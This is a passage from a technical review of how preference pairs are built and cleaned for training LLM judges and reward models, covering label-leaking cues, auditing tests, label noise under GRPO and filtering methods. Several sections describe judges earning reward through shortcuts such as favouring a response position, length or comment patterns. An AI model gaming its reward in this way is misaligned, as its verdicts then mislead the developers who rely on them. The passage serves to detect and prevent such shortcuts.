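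Mutated code can also reveal its label. A model asked to insert a bug may add a comment that points it out, such as "off-by-one error here", which lets the judge identify the broken program without finding the bug itself. Chen and colleagues note that such comments were removed when Code-Preference-Pairs was built. A builder who does this should clean both programs the same way. If the cleaning removes every comment from the broken program and none from the working one, the judge can identify the broken program by its lack of comments.

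### Response order

The order of the responses is also a cue if the chosen response usually comes first. A judge that always answered "A" would then earn a high reward without reading either response. Shuffling the order of each pair prevents this, since "A" is then right only half the time.

For J1, Whitehouse and colleagues went further and put both orders of every pair in the same training batch. They compared this with using one random order per pair for the 8-billion-parameter judge:

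| Training data | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: verdict flips | PPE Correctness: right in both orders | PPE Correctness: verdict flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 36.6% | 32.9% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders | 42.0% | 27.7% | 39.1% | 36.8% |

The gain on JudgeBench is only 19 of 350 pairs, and training on both orders made almost no difference on PPE Correctness, which has about 12,700 pairs. The judge also still favored one position on JudgeBench. Its accuracy differed between the two test orders by 11.1 points after training on one order per pair, and by 11.7 points in the opposite direction after training on both.

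The arithmetic of GRPO suggests why. Suppose 7 of 8 rollouts pick whichever response comes first, regardless of content. When the chosen response is first, those seven get an advantage of +0.38 each and the other gets −2.65. When it is second, the signs are reversed. The two updates roughly cancel, so training neither rewards nor discourages the habit. With one random order per pair, the updates also cancel on average over many pairs, but any single batch may push the judge toward one position. The reward can discourage the habit directly only if it depends on the verdicts in both orders, as in the J1 variant that gives reward only when both are correct.

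Including both orders of each pair is still a sensible default if the builder can run twice as many judgments. It balances position exactly within every source and batch, which a single shuffle does only approximately. It also stops the judge from memorizing which position was right for a particular pair.

### Auditing the pairs before training

A builder can look for cues with three inexpensive tests. The first is to train a small classifier to pick the chosen response from each pair without seeing the prompt, then test it on pairs from prompts not used in training. If it does much better than 50%, the responses alone reveal the label.

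A classifier that can't see the request can be accurate even when the data is sound, because some errors are visible in the response alone. A program with a syntax error, for example, is bad whatever the task was. Results on altered-request pairs are easier to interpret, because both responses are supposed to be good answers to some request, so the classifier should do little better than chance. For math and code, it helps to use a simple classifier that counts words, since a capable language model could work out the problem from the solutions and judge them on their merits.

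The builder should run the test separately on each source. Suppose a cue reveals every label in one source, which makes up 30% of the data, and the classifier guesses on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 50% = 65%, which could be mistaken for a modest ability to recognize good writing. Its accuracy on the flawed source alone would be 100%.

The second test is to always choose the longer response and measure how often that matches the label. An accuracy of 35% is as much of a warning as 65%, because the judge can just as easily learn to prefer the shorter response. The standard error is about 1.6 points with 1,000 pairs and larger with fewer, so results from small sources can be further from 50% by chance. The same test works for the number of headings, bullet points, code blocks or conversation turns.

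The third test is a search for one-sided tokens. For each token, the builder counts the pairs in which it appears only in the chosen response and those in which it appears only in the rejected one. If the token is unrelated to the label, the two counts should be about equal, and the chance that 30 such pairs all have it on the rejected side is 1 in 2³⁰, about one in a billion. That result would stand out even in a search over 100,000 tokens. The marker described in RM-R1 would have appeared in roughly 23,000 pairs, always on the rejected side. The search has to use the raw text because software that displays conversations often hides such markers.

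Some one-sided tokens are harmless. For example, "sorry" may appear mostly in rejected responses because the model refused reasonable requests, and those refusals are worse responses. Someone has to read a sample of the pairs to decide whether a token is harmless.

These tests find cues in the data but don't show whether a judge uses them. To find out, the builder can hide the prompt from the trained judge and ask for its verdicts again. On altered-request pairs, accuracy should drop to about 50%. If it stays high, the judge has been getting those pairs right without comparing the responses with the request.

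## What wrong and contested labels do to training

Cues can mislead a judge even when every label is correct, but a wrong label misleads it more directly by rewarding it for picking the worse response.

A label can be wrong because of a slip or a shared bias, and some pairs are contested, so neither label is wrong. Suppose annotators compare two emails to a landlord, and only one mentions how long the heating has been off. An annotator who prefers that email but clicks on the other has made a slip, and another annotator would probably label the pair correctly. If annotators choose the other email because it is longer and sounds more professional, they share a systematic bias, and asking more of them produces the same wrong label. But if one email is firm and the other friendly, and they are otherwise equally good, the pair is contested, meaning that competent people will disagree and neither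 choice is a mistake.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in human-labeled datasets into ten categories and found that most disagreements came from causes such as underspecified prompts and differences in response style, not from careless labeling. Research on "noisy" preferences often treats all such disagreements as labeling mistakes.

### Estimates of error and disagreement

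One way to estimate the error rate is to measure how often annotators agree. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, cite agreement rates of 60–70% from Anthropic and NVIDIA, and earlier studies that put noise at 20–40% of open preference data. If each annotator slips independently with probability $e$, two of them agree with probability

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \quad\text{so}\quad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

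Agreement of 60% would then mean that 28% of individual labels are wrong, and agreement of 70% would mean 18%. The true error rate is lower if many of the disagreements concern contested pairs, and higher if annotators share a bias, because two people who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

Another way is to look for labels that a model finds surprising. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with a model's predictions and flags those that look unlikely:

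| Dataset | Labeled by | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP (votes on Reddit comments) | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The two high figures probably don't mean that 39% and 48% of the preferences are wrong. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half the number of samples in the table, so Cleanlab seems to have received single responses labeled "chosen" or "rejected". These labels are relative, so a mediocre answer can be the chosen one because the alternative was worse, and a model given only that answer will reasonably predict "rejected". The low figures may be too low, since they measure how predictable the labels are. If GPT-4 consistently overrated long answers in UltraFeedback, a model could learn that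 pattern, and Cleanlab would flag few of the errors.

Neither method gives a reliable error rate for a judge's training pairs. A rate of 20% is plausible for crowdsourced comparisons and useful for working out how wrong labels affect training.

### How a flipped label changes the GRPO update

In the Schrödinger pair, 7 of 8 rollouts chose the better response. Flipping the label changes every reward $r$ to $1-r$. The group's mean goes from 7/8 to 1/8, the standard deviation stays at 0.331, and every advantage changes sign. The seven right verdicts each get −0.38 instead of +0.38, and the one wrong verdict and the argument that led to it get +2.65 instead of −2.65.

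The reversal is exact only if every rollout ends in a readable verdict. A rollout without one gets no reward under either label. If 6 rollouts are right, 1 is wrong and 1 is unreadable, the unreadable one gets an advantage of −1.73 with the correct label and −0.38 with the flipped one, so training discourages it either way.

A flipped label has no effect when all the rollouts in a group agree, because they all get the same reward and their advantages are zero with or without the flip. If the judge picks the better response 95% of the time, all the rollouts agree in 66% of groups of 8.

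Now suppose that labels are wrong at random with probability $e$. Leaving out the clipping and the drift penalty, the average advantage for a rollout is

$$(1-e)A_i + e(-A_i) = (1-2e)A_i.$$

With 20% of labels wrong, the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size. With 40% wrong, it keeps 20% of its size. At 50% it is zero, and above 50% it points in the opposite direction.

Random label errors still hinder training even though they leave the average direction of the updates unchanged. Each pair still produces a full-size update, but some of the updates now cancel out. If updates vary a lot from pair to pair, the judge needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs for the same signal-to-noise ratio. That is 2.8 times as many at a 20% error rate and 25 times as many at 40%. The drift penalty also stays the same while the average reward signal shrinks, so the judge stays closer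 to its starting point. And a wrong stored label is repeated on every pass through the data, so the judge can memorize it.

### Errors that follow a pattern

The calculation changes if errors depend on something visible in the responses. Suppose the longer response is truly better in half the pairs. Annotators label all of those correctly, but when the shorter response is better they wrongly choose the longer one 40% of the time. Overall, 20% of labels are wrong, as before. Yet the average update now keeps its full size on pairs where the longer response is better and only 20% of its size on the others. Written as a sum, it is

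$$0.6 \times (\text{update from correct labels}) + 0.4 \times (\text{update from always labeling the longer response as better}).$$

The second term is a consistent bias toward length, and collecting more pairs from the same annotators won't average it out. The same is true of confident wording, bullet points or any other style that annotators overrate.

Copying the annotators' mistake doesn't increase the judge's expected reward here, because even when the shorter response is better, the labels are right 60% of the time. It would do so only if more than half of those labels were wrong. Errors concentrated in hard pairs also change the direction of the combined update, because those pairs lose more of their influence than easy ones. With errors on 5% of easy pairs and 35% of hard ones, updates from easy pairs keep 90% of their size and updates from hard pairs keep 30%, so the judge learns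 mainly from the easy pairs.

Most noise experiments flip labels at random and so leave this problem out. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) is an exception. It includes flips that depend on length and create a bias toward shorter responses, but it applies them to a policy trained directly on preferences, not to a judge.

### Contested pairs

Suppose 60% of competent people prefer the firm email to the friendly one, and the dataset has many such pairs with one person's choice as the label for each. A judge that picks the firm email with probability $p$ earns on average

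$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.$$

A judge that picks the firm email 60% of the time, matching the split in opinion, gets an average reward of 0.52. A judge that picks it every time gets 0.60, so training favors always picking the majority's choice. A scalar reward model trained on the same pairs would learn a score difference of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% probability for the firm email. It can at least represent a near tie, although Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models and language-model judges both fail to account for such disagreement in practice.

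A larger majority pushes the judge harder, but the judge ends up equally one-sided whether 60% or 95% of people agree. A policy later trained on its verdicts will also learn to be firm every time.

### Random flips in scalar reward models

A wrong label affects a scalar reward model differently from a judge trained with GRPO, because the reward model's loss depends on how confident it is. If the model scores the better response 3 points higher, a correct label produces a gradient of magnitude $\sigma(-3) \approx 0.05$ on the score difference, and a wrong label produces one of $\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$. One wrong label therefore offsets about twenty correct ones on similar pairs, compared with one under GRPO.

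Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets after flipping some of the labels at random. Its accuracy on RewardBench was:

| Training set | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| Skywork | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

The model trained on HH-RLHF hardly changed on RewardBench, but its accuracy there was already low. On held-out pairs from HH-RLHF itself, its accuracy fell from 68.1% to 60.0% with 40% of labels flipped, so its RewardBench score understates the damage. The Skywork model started much higher and lost 14 points with 20% flipped. Experiments on datasets that are already noisy could easily make label errors look harmless.

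A reward model can also get worse in ways that its accuracy doesn't show. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tests how flipping 0% to 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF affects two reward models. The smaller one, based on DeBERTa, stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of labels flipped, but the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected responses had already halved at 16%. The gap for the other, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, halved at 33%. The loss function predicts roughly this pattern. With a share $e$ of labels flipped, the score difference that minimizes the loss on a clear-cut pair is $\log((1-e)/e)$, which falls from 2.2 at 10% to 0.85 at 30% but stays positive until 50%.

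The scores also followed length more closely as the noise increased. A model trained with half its labels flipped ranked responses by length instead of at random. Random errors can therefore make a model rely more on a cue that is unrelated to the errors.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, seem to find more robustness on HelpSteer2. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the full seven-level preference and replaced some labels with a random level:

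| Labels replaced | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance with 25% of labels replaced matches the result with clean labels, which is true on RM-Bench but not on RewardBench. The percentages also overstate the noise, because a random level reverses the preference only 3 times in 7, makes the pair a tie 1 time in 7, and otherwise leaves the winner unchanged. Replacing 25% of labels therefore reverses about 11% of preferences and turns another 4% into ties.

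Even moving every label up or down by one level left RewardBench accuracy at 84.6%. That matters little for most judges trained by reinforcement learning, since a one-level shift never swaps the winner and the loser.

### Wrong answers in training for math and SQL

The most thorough experiments with GRPO are on models that solve problems. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems after replacing some or all of the stored answers with wrong ones. With 10% of the answers wrong, accuracy was 1.5 points below the clean result, and the gap grew steadily to 9.8 points at 100%. The 1.5-point drop could be ordinary variation, but the steady decline is less likely to be.

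In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues tested models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and reported that one trained entirely on wrong answers scored within 5 points of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang took data from that paper and rechecked the supposedly wrong answers with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection. They removed 16.4% of the data, mostly answers that were right. Some were valid alternatives to the stored answer, and others had the right value in a different format. A model trained on the remaining 12,769 problems scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data, no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box.

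Other findings of robustness come from experiments with noise that is easier to average out. Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found large gains with up to 40% of rewards flipped at random. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports only a small drop in performance for an image-generating policy when each comparison between images had a 10% chance of being reversed. The derivation above gives some reason to expect this, since random flips at those rates leave the average update pointing in the right direction. Zhu and Kang object that real checkers don't make errors at random but get particular questions wrong every time.

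Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and corrected the 372 (62%) that contained mistakes. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. This is strong evidence that human errors harm training, but a builder would expect a much lower error rate in a carefully made preference set.

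The size of these losses doesn't carry over directly to judges. In math, a wrong stored answer often just removes the problem from training. If the stored answer to the divisor problem is 23, rollouts that reach 24 get no reward, and unless another rollout reaches 23, the whole group has zero advantage. A wrong answer does more harm when it is one of the model's own typical mistakes, as in Zhu and Kang's math data. A math model trained only on wrong answers ends up about as good as one rewarded for formatting. A judge has only two verdicts, so any rollout that picks the worse response matches a wrong label and is rewarded. A judge trained only on flipped labels would therefore learn to pick the worse response.

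### Correcting the reward for known noise

If a developer knows how often rewards are wrong, a formula can compensate on average. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, consider a checker that accepts wrong answers at a rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at a rate $\rho^-$. They replace the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}.$$

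If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, correcting for these errors changes a reward of 1 to 1.29 and a reward of 0 to −0.14. A right answer then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 ≈ 0, as they would with a perfect checker.

In standard GRPO this changes nothing, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without noise, or use Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division. Some of their results with Dr. GRPO and artificially flipped rewards were:

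| Model and test | $\rho^+$, $\rho^-$ | No noise | Noise, uncorrected | Noise, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, GSM8K | 0.4, 0.5 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH | 0.1, 0.2 | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% |

The correction helped in each case, but possibly not by removing noise. El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of rates for all prompts, so in Dr. GRPO the formula multiplies every advantage by the same number (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 in the first row), which is equivalent to increasing the weight of the reward relative to the drift penalty. The Llama model did better with noise and the correction than without noise, which suggests that its original settings were too conservative. Weakening the drift penalty in a noisy run, without the correction, might have helped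 as much.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports gains from two corrections based on known error rates. Zhu and Kang tested one of these corrections on their own math data, with half the answers wrong, and gave it the true noise rate. Neither it nor four other GRPO variants did better than plain GRPO, and all five stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data.

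There is even less to correct when training a judge. El Mansouri and colleagues' noise affects each rollout separately, whereas a wrong stored label reverses the rewards of the whole group and leaves their standard deviation unchanged. Both error rates equal $e$, and the correction multiplies every advantage by $1/(1-2e)$. At 20% noise, this restores the average size of the update, but it amplifies the updates from wrong labels as much as those from right ones. Applying the correction separately to each source would most amplify the updates from the source with the worst labels.

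### The missing experiment on judges

There seems to be no published experiment that flips a known share of labels and then trains a reasoning judge on them with GRPO. The closest evidence comes from ConsistRM. Even without its critique bonus, training on the judge's own labels worked almost as well as training on human labels, although about a fifth of the judge's labels initially disagreed with the human ones. So training can apparently work despite a fair amount of disagreement with annotators, but unlike stored labels, the judge's own labels became more accurate during training.

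A builder could run the experiment cheaply on math pairs with carefully checked answers, where the original labels can be trusted. One judge would train on the clean pairs, a second on the same pairs with 20% of the labels flipped at random, and a third with the same number flipped, but only where the shorter response is correct. If the arithmetic above is right, the second judge should match the first after training on about three times as many pairs. The third should keep preferring longer responses however many pairs it trains on, and a builder could detect this with RM-Bench's hard comparisons.

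## Filtering and relabeling doubtful pairs

A builder can deal with wrongly labeled pairs by dropping them or swapping the chosen and rejected responses. The builder doesn't know which labels are wrong, so every method relies on an indirect sign, such as disagreement among annotators, a strong model that picks the other response, or a model that has trouble learning the pair during training. All of these signs also appear in pairs that are correctly labeled but hard, and in pairs on which reasonable people differ.

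### Agreement between annotators

If several people label each pair, the builder can keep only the pairs on which they all agree. Suppose three annotators each pick the better response 80% of the time, independently of one another. Their majority is right on 89.6% of pairs. All three agree on 52% of pairs, and they are right on 98.5% of those. Requiring unanimity therefore cuts the error rate from 10.4% to 1.5% but discards nearly half the data. It doesn't correct a bias that the annotators share, and it is impossible with sources such as Chatbot Arena, where each pair has one vote.

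A threshold on preference strength works similarly. On HelpSteer's scale, a builder might keep "better" and "much better" and drop "slightly better". Annotators probably make more mistakes on slight preferences, so the remaining labels should be more accurate. But the judge is then not trained on responses that are close in quality, which are mostly what a policy will produce once it has improved.

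### Agreement with a strong model

Most training sets have only one label per pair, so builders often use a model as the second opinion. Take 10,000 pairs, 10% of them mislabeled, and a model that prefers the truly better response 90% of the time whether the label is right or wrong. The builder drops every pair on which the model disagrees with the label:

| | Model agrees (kept) | Model disagrees (dropped) |
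|---|---|---|
| 9,000 correct labels | 8,100 | 900 |
| 1,000 wrong labels | 100 | 900 |

The error rate falls from 10% to 1.2%. If the errors are random, $n$ pairs with error rate $e$ are worth about $n(1-2e)^2$ correctly labeled pairs, by the signal-to-noise estimate for GRPO. The original set is then worth about 6,400 clean pairs, and the filtered set, though smaller, about 7,800. The model alone would have mislabeled 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs, so the benefit comes from combining two imperfect sources.

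The drawback is that filtering also removes the 900 correctly labeled pairs that the model misjudges, which could have been used to train the judge to avoid the model's mistakes. In the filtered set, every label matches the model's verdict, so a judge that imitated the model perfectly would earn full reward, including on the 100 pairs with wrong labels. Half of the pairs where the model and the label disagree are mislabeled, so keeping only those pairs to get harder training data would produce an average update of zero.

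The filter also works less well if the model and the labelers make the same mistakes. If both overrate long responses, the model might agree with 600 of the 1,000 wrong labels instead of 100. About 6.9% of the kept labels would then be wrong, and most of those errors would favor the longer response.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* uses this kind of filter, with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as the second opinion. For each pair, Qwen wrote criteria, a verdict on each criterion and an overall verdict. Only the overall verdict had to match the label. We can't tell how many pairs the filter removed, because the paper gives 109,000 as both the number collected and the number left after filtering. Its ablations don't include a judge trained without the filter.

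The same large model shaped the judge in two other ways. The judge first learned to imitate the model's written evaluations of 20,000 pairs. The researchers also used 10,000 single-criterion examples from those evaluations to train a smaller model, which then rewarded the judge's verdicts on individual criteria during reinforcement learning. If Qwen overrates cautious answers, the filter would remove pairs in which people preferred the blunt answer, the written evaluations would give reasons for preferring caution, and the smaller model would reward the judge for agreeing.

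This matters most for the HelpSteer3 pairs, where the filter lets a model's output override the labels of several human annotators. A builder can limit the damage by exempting labels from sources more reliable than the model, such as unit tests. Having people read a sample of the dropped pairs from each source also helps, because the filter should not apply to a source where it mostly removes correct labels.

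### Dropping a pair or flipping its label

Instead of dropping a pair, the builder can flip its label to match the model. If a share $e$ of labels are wrong and the model is right with probability $a$, the share of disagreements that are mislabeled is

$$\frac{ea}{ea + (1-e)(1-a)}.$$

This exceeds one half only when $e > 1-a$, so flipping beats keeping the original labels only if the labels are wrong more often than the model is. If the model is right 90% of the time, 32% of disagreements are mislabeled when 5% of all labels are wrong, 50% when 10% are wrong, and 79% when 30% are wrong. Flipping therefore makes sense for labels from an old model but is risky for careful human labels.

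The DeepSeek-GRM group reportedly relabeled part of UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4 in 2023. This is sensible because a newer model may well be more accurate.

Another step in the same project could undo this kind of cleaning. To build data for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek sampled judgments from an existing model and kept those whose scores matched the label. This would exclude many mislabeled pairs, because a capable model rarely picks the worse response. But the model also failed on some correctly labeled pairs, so they added an option to include the label in the prompt. If the label is wrong, the model then writes an argument for the worse response, which enters the training data. They also noticed that judgments written with the label in the prompt sometimes skipped the reasoning, especially on reasoning tasks.

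### Human labels as a guide for models: Skywork-Reward-V2

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe the largest published filtering effort. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and used those to train eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Because all eight are scalar reward models, the results are only indirect evidence about reasoning judges.

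The work began with a small human-labeled set. Language models first described each pair's task type, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good response should contain. Annotators then checked these notes and decided which response was better. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision. Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 100,000 in total. Each label cost $0.10 to $0.70.

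Liu and colleagues then repeated the following steps eight times, building up about a million pairs:

1. They trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labeled, and tested it on the human-labeled pairs.
2. For each human-labeled pair, they searched the unchecked pool for similar ones. They retrieved up to eight if the reward model had picked the wrong response, and fewer the more confidently it had picked the right one. At 70% confidence they retrieved up to three, and at 90% only one.
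3. Several language models labeled the new pairs by vote, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples.

A second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. Liu and colleagues trained a separate "gold" reward model on only the human-verified pairs. They kept a pair if its original label matched the gold model's choice and also matched the choice of either the best first-stage reward model or the language-model judges.

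They tested the procedure on an early version of the pool with 16 million pairs. The table gives average benchmark scores for reward models trained on the data accumulated by each round. "Models alone" means filtering by the current reward model and language models, with no human-labeled examples:

| Round | Unfiltered | Human-guided filter | Human-guided, discards flipped and added | Models alone | Models alone, discards flipped and added |
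|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Adding more unfiltered data barely helped. Filtering by models alone helped slightly, and filtering with human guidance added nearly 7 points by the last round. Flipping the labels of the discarded pairs added another 4 points with human guidance and almost nothing without it.

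The rule for flipping explains this difference. Liu and colleagues had people check samples of the kept and flipped pairs. With the final filter, people agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones. With the group's 2024 Skywork model, which has 8 billion parameters, as the filter, they agreed with only 57% of the flipped labels, close to the 50% expected by chance. If the 86% and 92% held for all 26 million kept and 14 million discarded pairs, people would reject about 41% of the original labels (0.65 × 14% + 0.35 × 92%). When so many labels are wrong, a good filter is right far more often than the labels it contradicts. Flipping labels in HelpSteer3 is unlikely to bring the same benefit.

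A smaller experiment on the first round shows what the annotators contributed. Starting from a reward model that scored 71.0, Liu and colleagues compared three ways for the same people to label pairs:

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also the model-written notes | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and other tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

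The three groups contained different pairs, and reward models trained on them beforehand varied by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labeling may be noise. Filtering by language models without human examples gained 0.1 points. Adding similar human-labeled pairs to the models' prompts gained about 0.9 points over plain model labeling. In this experiment, human labels helped mainly when annotators had the means to check the responses.

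The best final model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open scalar model, which had 70 billion parameters. An experimental version that also trained on flipped pairs from the discarded 14 million reached 88.6%. But the model based on Qwen3 8B, trained on the same 26 million pairs, averaged only 79.3%. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the Llama version scored 86.5% and the Qwen version 70.1%. So the scores depend a lot on the starting model, for reasons the paper doesn't explain.

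The language models that helped with labeling averaged 86.0% when they voted on the same benchmarks, about the same as the 8B Llama model, but the 8B model didn't simply reproduce their strengths. The labeling models were clearly better on PPE Correctness (89.6% against 83.4%) and JudgeBench (87.8% against 80.0%), but slightly worse on PPE Preference (75.7% against 77.3%).

These gains may be smaller for judges trained with GRPO, because a wrong label does less damage to them than to a confident scalar reward model.

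### Signs of trouble during training

The loss during reward model training can also point to doubtful pairs. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang and colleagues trained a scalar reward model on HH-RLHF and recorded the loss on each pair over several passes. Most pairs had a low, stable loss. Others had a consistently high loss, which suggested a wrong label or a hard comparison. In a third group, the loss fluctuated and the predictions were close to random. People also had difficulty telling the two responses apart in many of these pairs. A reward model trained only on the stable, low-loss pairs produced a better policy than one trained on the full dataset.

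A model that selects its own training pairs tends to reinforce its own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' Collaborative Reward Modeling therefore trains two reward models together. In each batch, each model selects the pairs on which it agrees most strongly with the label, and the other model trains on that selection. If the builder expects 20% of labels to be wrong, each model selects 80% of the batch. The method also moves from clear-cut pairs to closer ones during training.

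Zhang and colleagues tested it with randomly flipped labels. RewardBench accuracy for standard training and for their method was:

| Training set | No flips: standard | No flips: collaborative | 20% flipped: standard | 20% flipped: collaborative | 40% flipped: standard | 40% flipped: collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 66.5% | 77.6% | 65.8% | 76.2% | 64.4% | 74.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8% | 74.6% | 70.2% | 74.0% | 66.5% | 72.1% |
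| Skywork | 83.9% | 86.2% | 69.4% | 78.8% | 60.6% | 69.4% |

On Skywork with 20% of labels flipped, the method recovered about two thirds of the 14 points that standard training lost. The largest gain was on HH-RLHF with no added flips. The noise already in that dataset may explain this, but so could the easy-to-hard ordering. Gains on held-out HH-RLHF pairs were smaller, at 4.3 points with no added flips and 1.1 points with 40% of labels flipped.

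The method has two practical limits. The builder has to estimate the noise rate in advance, which is easy in an experiment with artificial flips and hard with real data. Also, two reward models that start from the same language model and train on the same pairs are likely to share biases. If both favor long responses, they will both select pairs that are wrongly labeled in favor of the longer response.

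### Should contested pairs stay?

A contested pair, such as the firm and friendly emails to the landlord, has no right label for a filter to find. Many builders remove these pairs. Liu and colleagues at Skywork found many in their pool, including some where the question was vague and both responses asked for clarification in different words. They prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those on which an annotator couldn't decide. In early experiments that they describe as under-studied, reward models trained on a mixture of opposing preferences tended to learn superficial patterns such as text format.

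Removing doubtful pairs can leave out minority views and close calls. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may not capture minority preferences and that some of the discarded pairs were probably useful. Benchmark scores are unlikely to show the loss because, as the Skywork group noticed, the pairs in several test sets have clear winners. A judge that handles close calls badly can still score well on them.

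Common filters also remove contested pairs unevenly. Suppose 100 pairs contrast a firm and a friendly email, with one vote each, and 60 votes favor the firm one. If the filtering model always picks the firm email, it keeps those 60 pairs and drops the other 40. The judge then trains on data in which every vote favors the firm email. Requiring three annotators to agree reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. They would be unanimous on 28% of such pairs, and 77% of those would favor the firm email.

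Removing every contested pair wouldn't make the judge neutral. The judge would still have to choose between, for example, a firm email and a friendly one, and its choice would depend on whatever it had learned from other pairs, perhaps a preference for length. If several people labeled each pair, it is better to train the judge on how their votes split. If each pair has only one vote, it is reasonable to drop pairs that are clearly matters of taste, as long as they are chosen by the type of prompt and not by which response won.

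### Soft labels, ties and weights

A soft label records a probability instead of a winner. If 60% of annotators prefer the firm email, the loss for a scalar reward model becomes

$$-0.6\log\sigma(d) - 0.4\log\sigma(-d),$$

where $d$ is the firm email's score minus the friendly email's. The loss is lowest at $d \approx 0.41$, the same mild preference that the model would learn from many single votes split 60 to 40.

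A cruder version, used in cDPO, assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on the Skywork set, cDPO raised RewardBench accuracy from 69.4% to 74.8% when 20% of labels were flipped, but by only about a point when 40% were flipped. With no labels flipped, it lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 81.5%.

Soft labels have no effect on a standard GRPO judge that must pick one response. If choosing the firm email gets a reward of 0.6 and choosing the friendly one gets 0.4, GRPO's normalization produces the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. To learn how people's preferences split, the judge would have to output a probability instead. Its reward could be $-(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the judge's probability that the firm email is better and $y$ is 1 or 0 according to one person's vote. If 60% of people prefer the firm email, an output of 60% gets −0.24 on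 average and an output of 100% gets −0.40, so the judge can learn the split even from single votes.

Another option is to let the judge call a tie and reward it for doing so when annotators were evenly split. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, the judge can call a tie on an individual criterion but not in its overall verdict. Forcing a choice on every criterion lowered the average score from 79.7% to 79.4%, a difference too small to show that ties helped.

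A builder can also keep pairs with a slight preference but give them less weight, for example by multiplying the advantages by 1/3 for pairs labeled "slightly better", 2/3 for "better" and 1 for "much better". The multiplication has to come after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel it.

Feng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*, replace GRPO's objective with one closer to a scalar reward model's. Their judge writes a critique of one response at a time, and its score is the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether the response is good. If the average scores of the chosen and rejected responses are $p^+$ and $p^-$, the judge's probability that the chosen one is better is $p^+/(p^+ + p^-)$. Training applies two weights:

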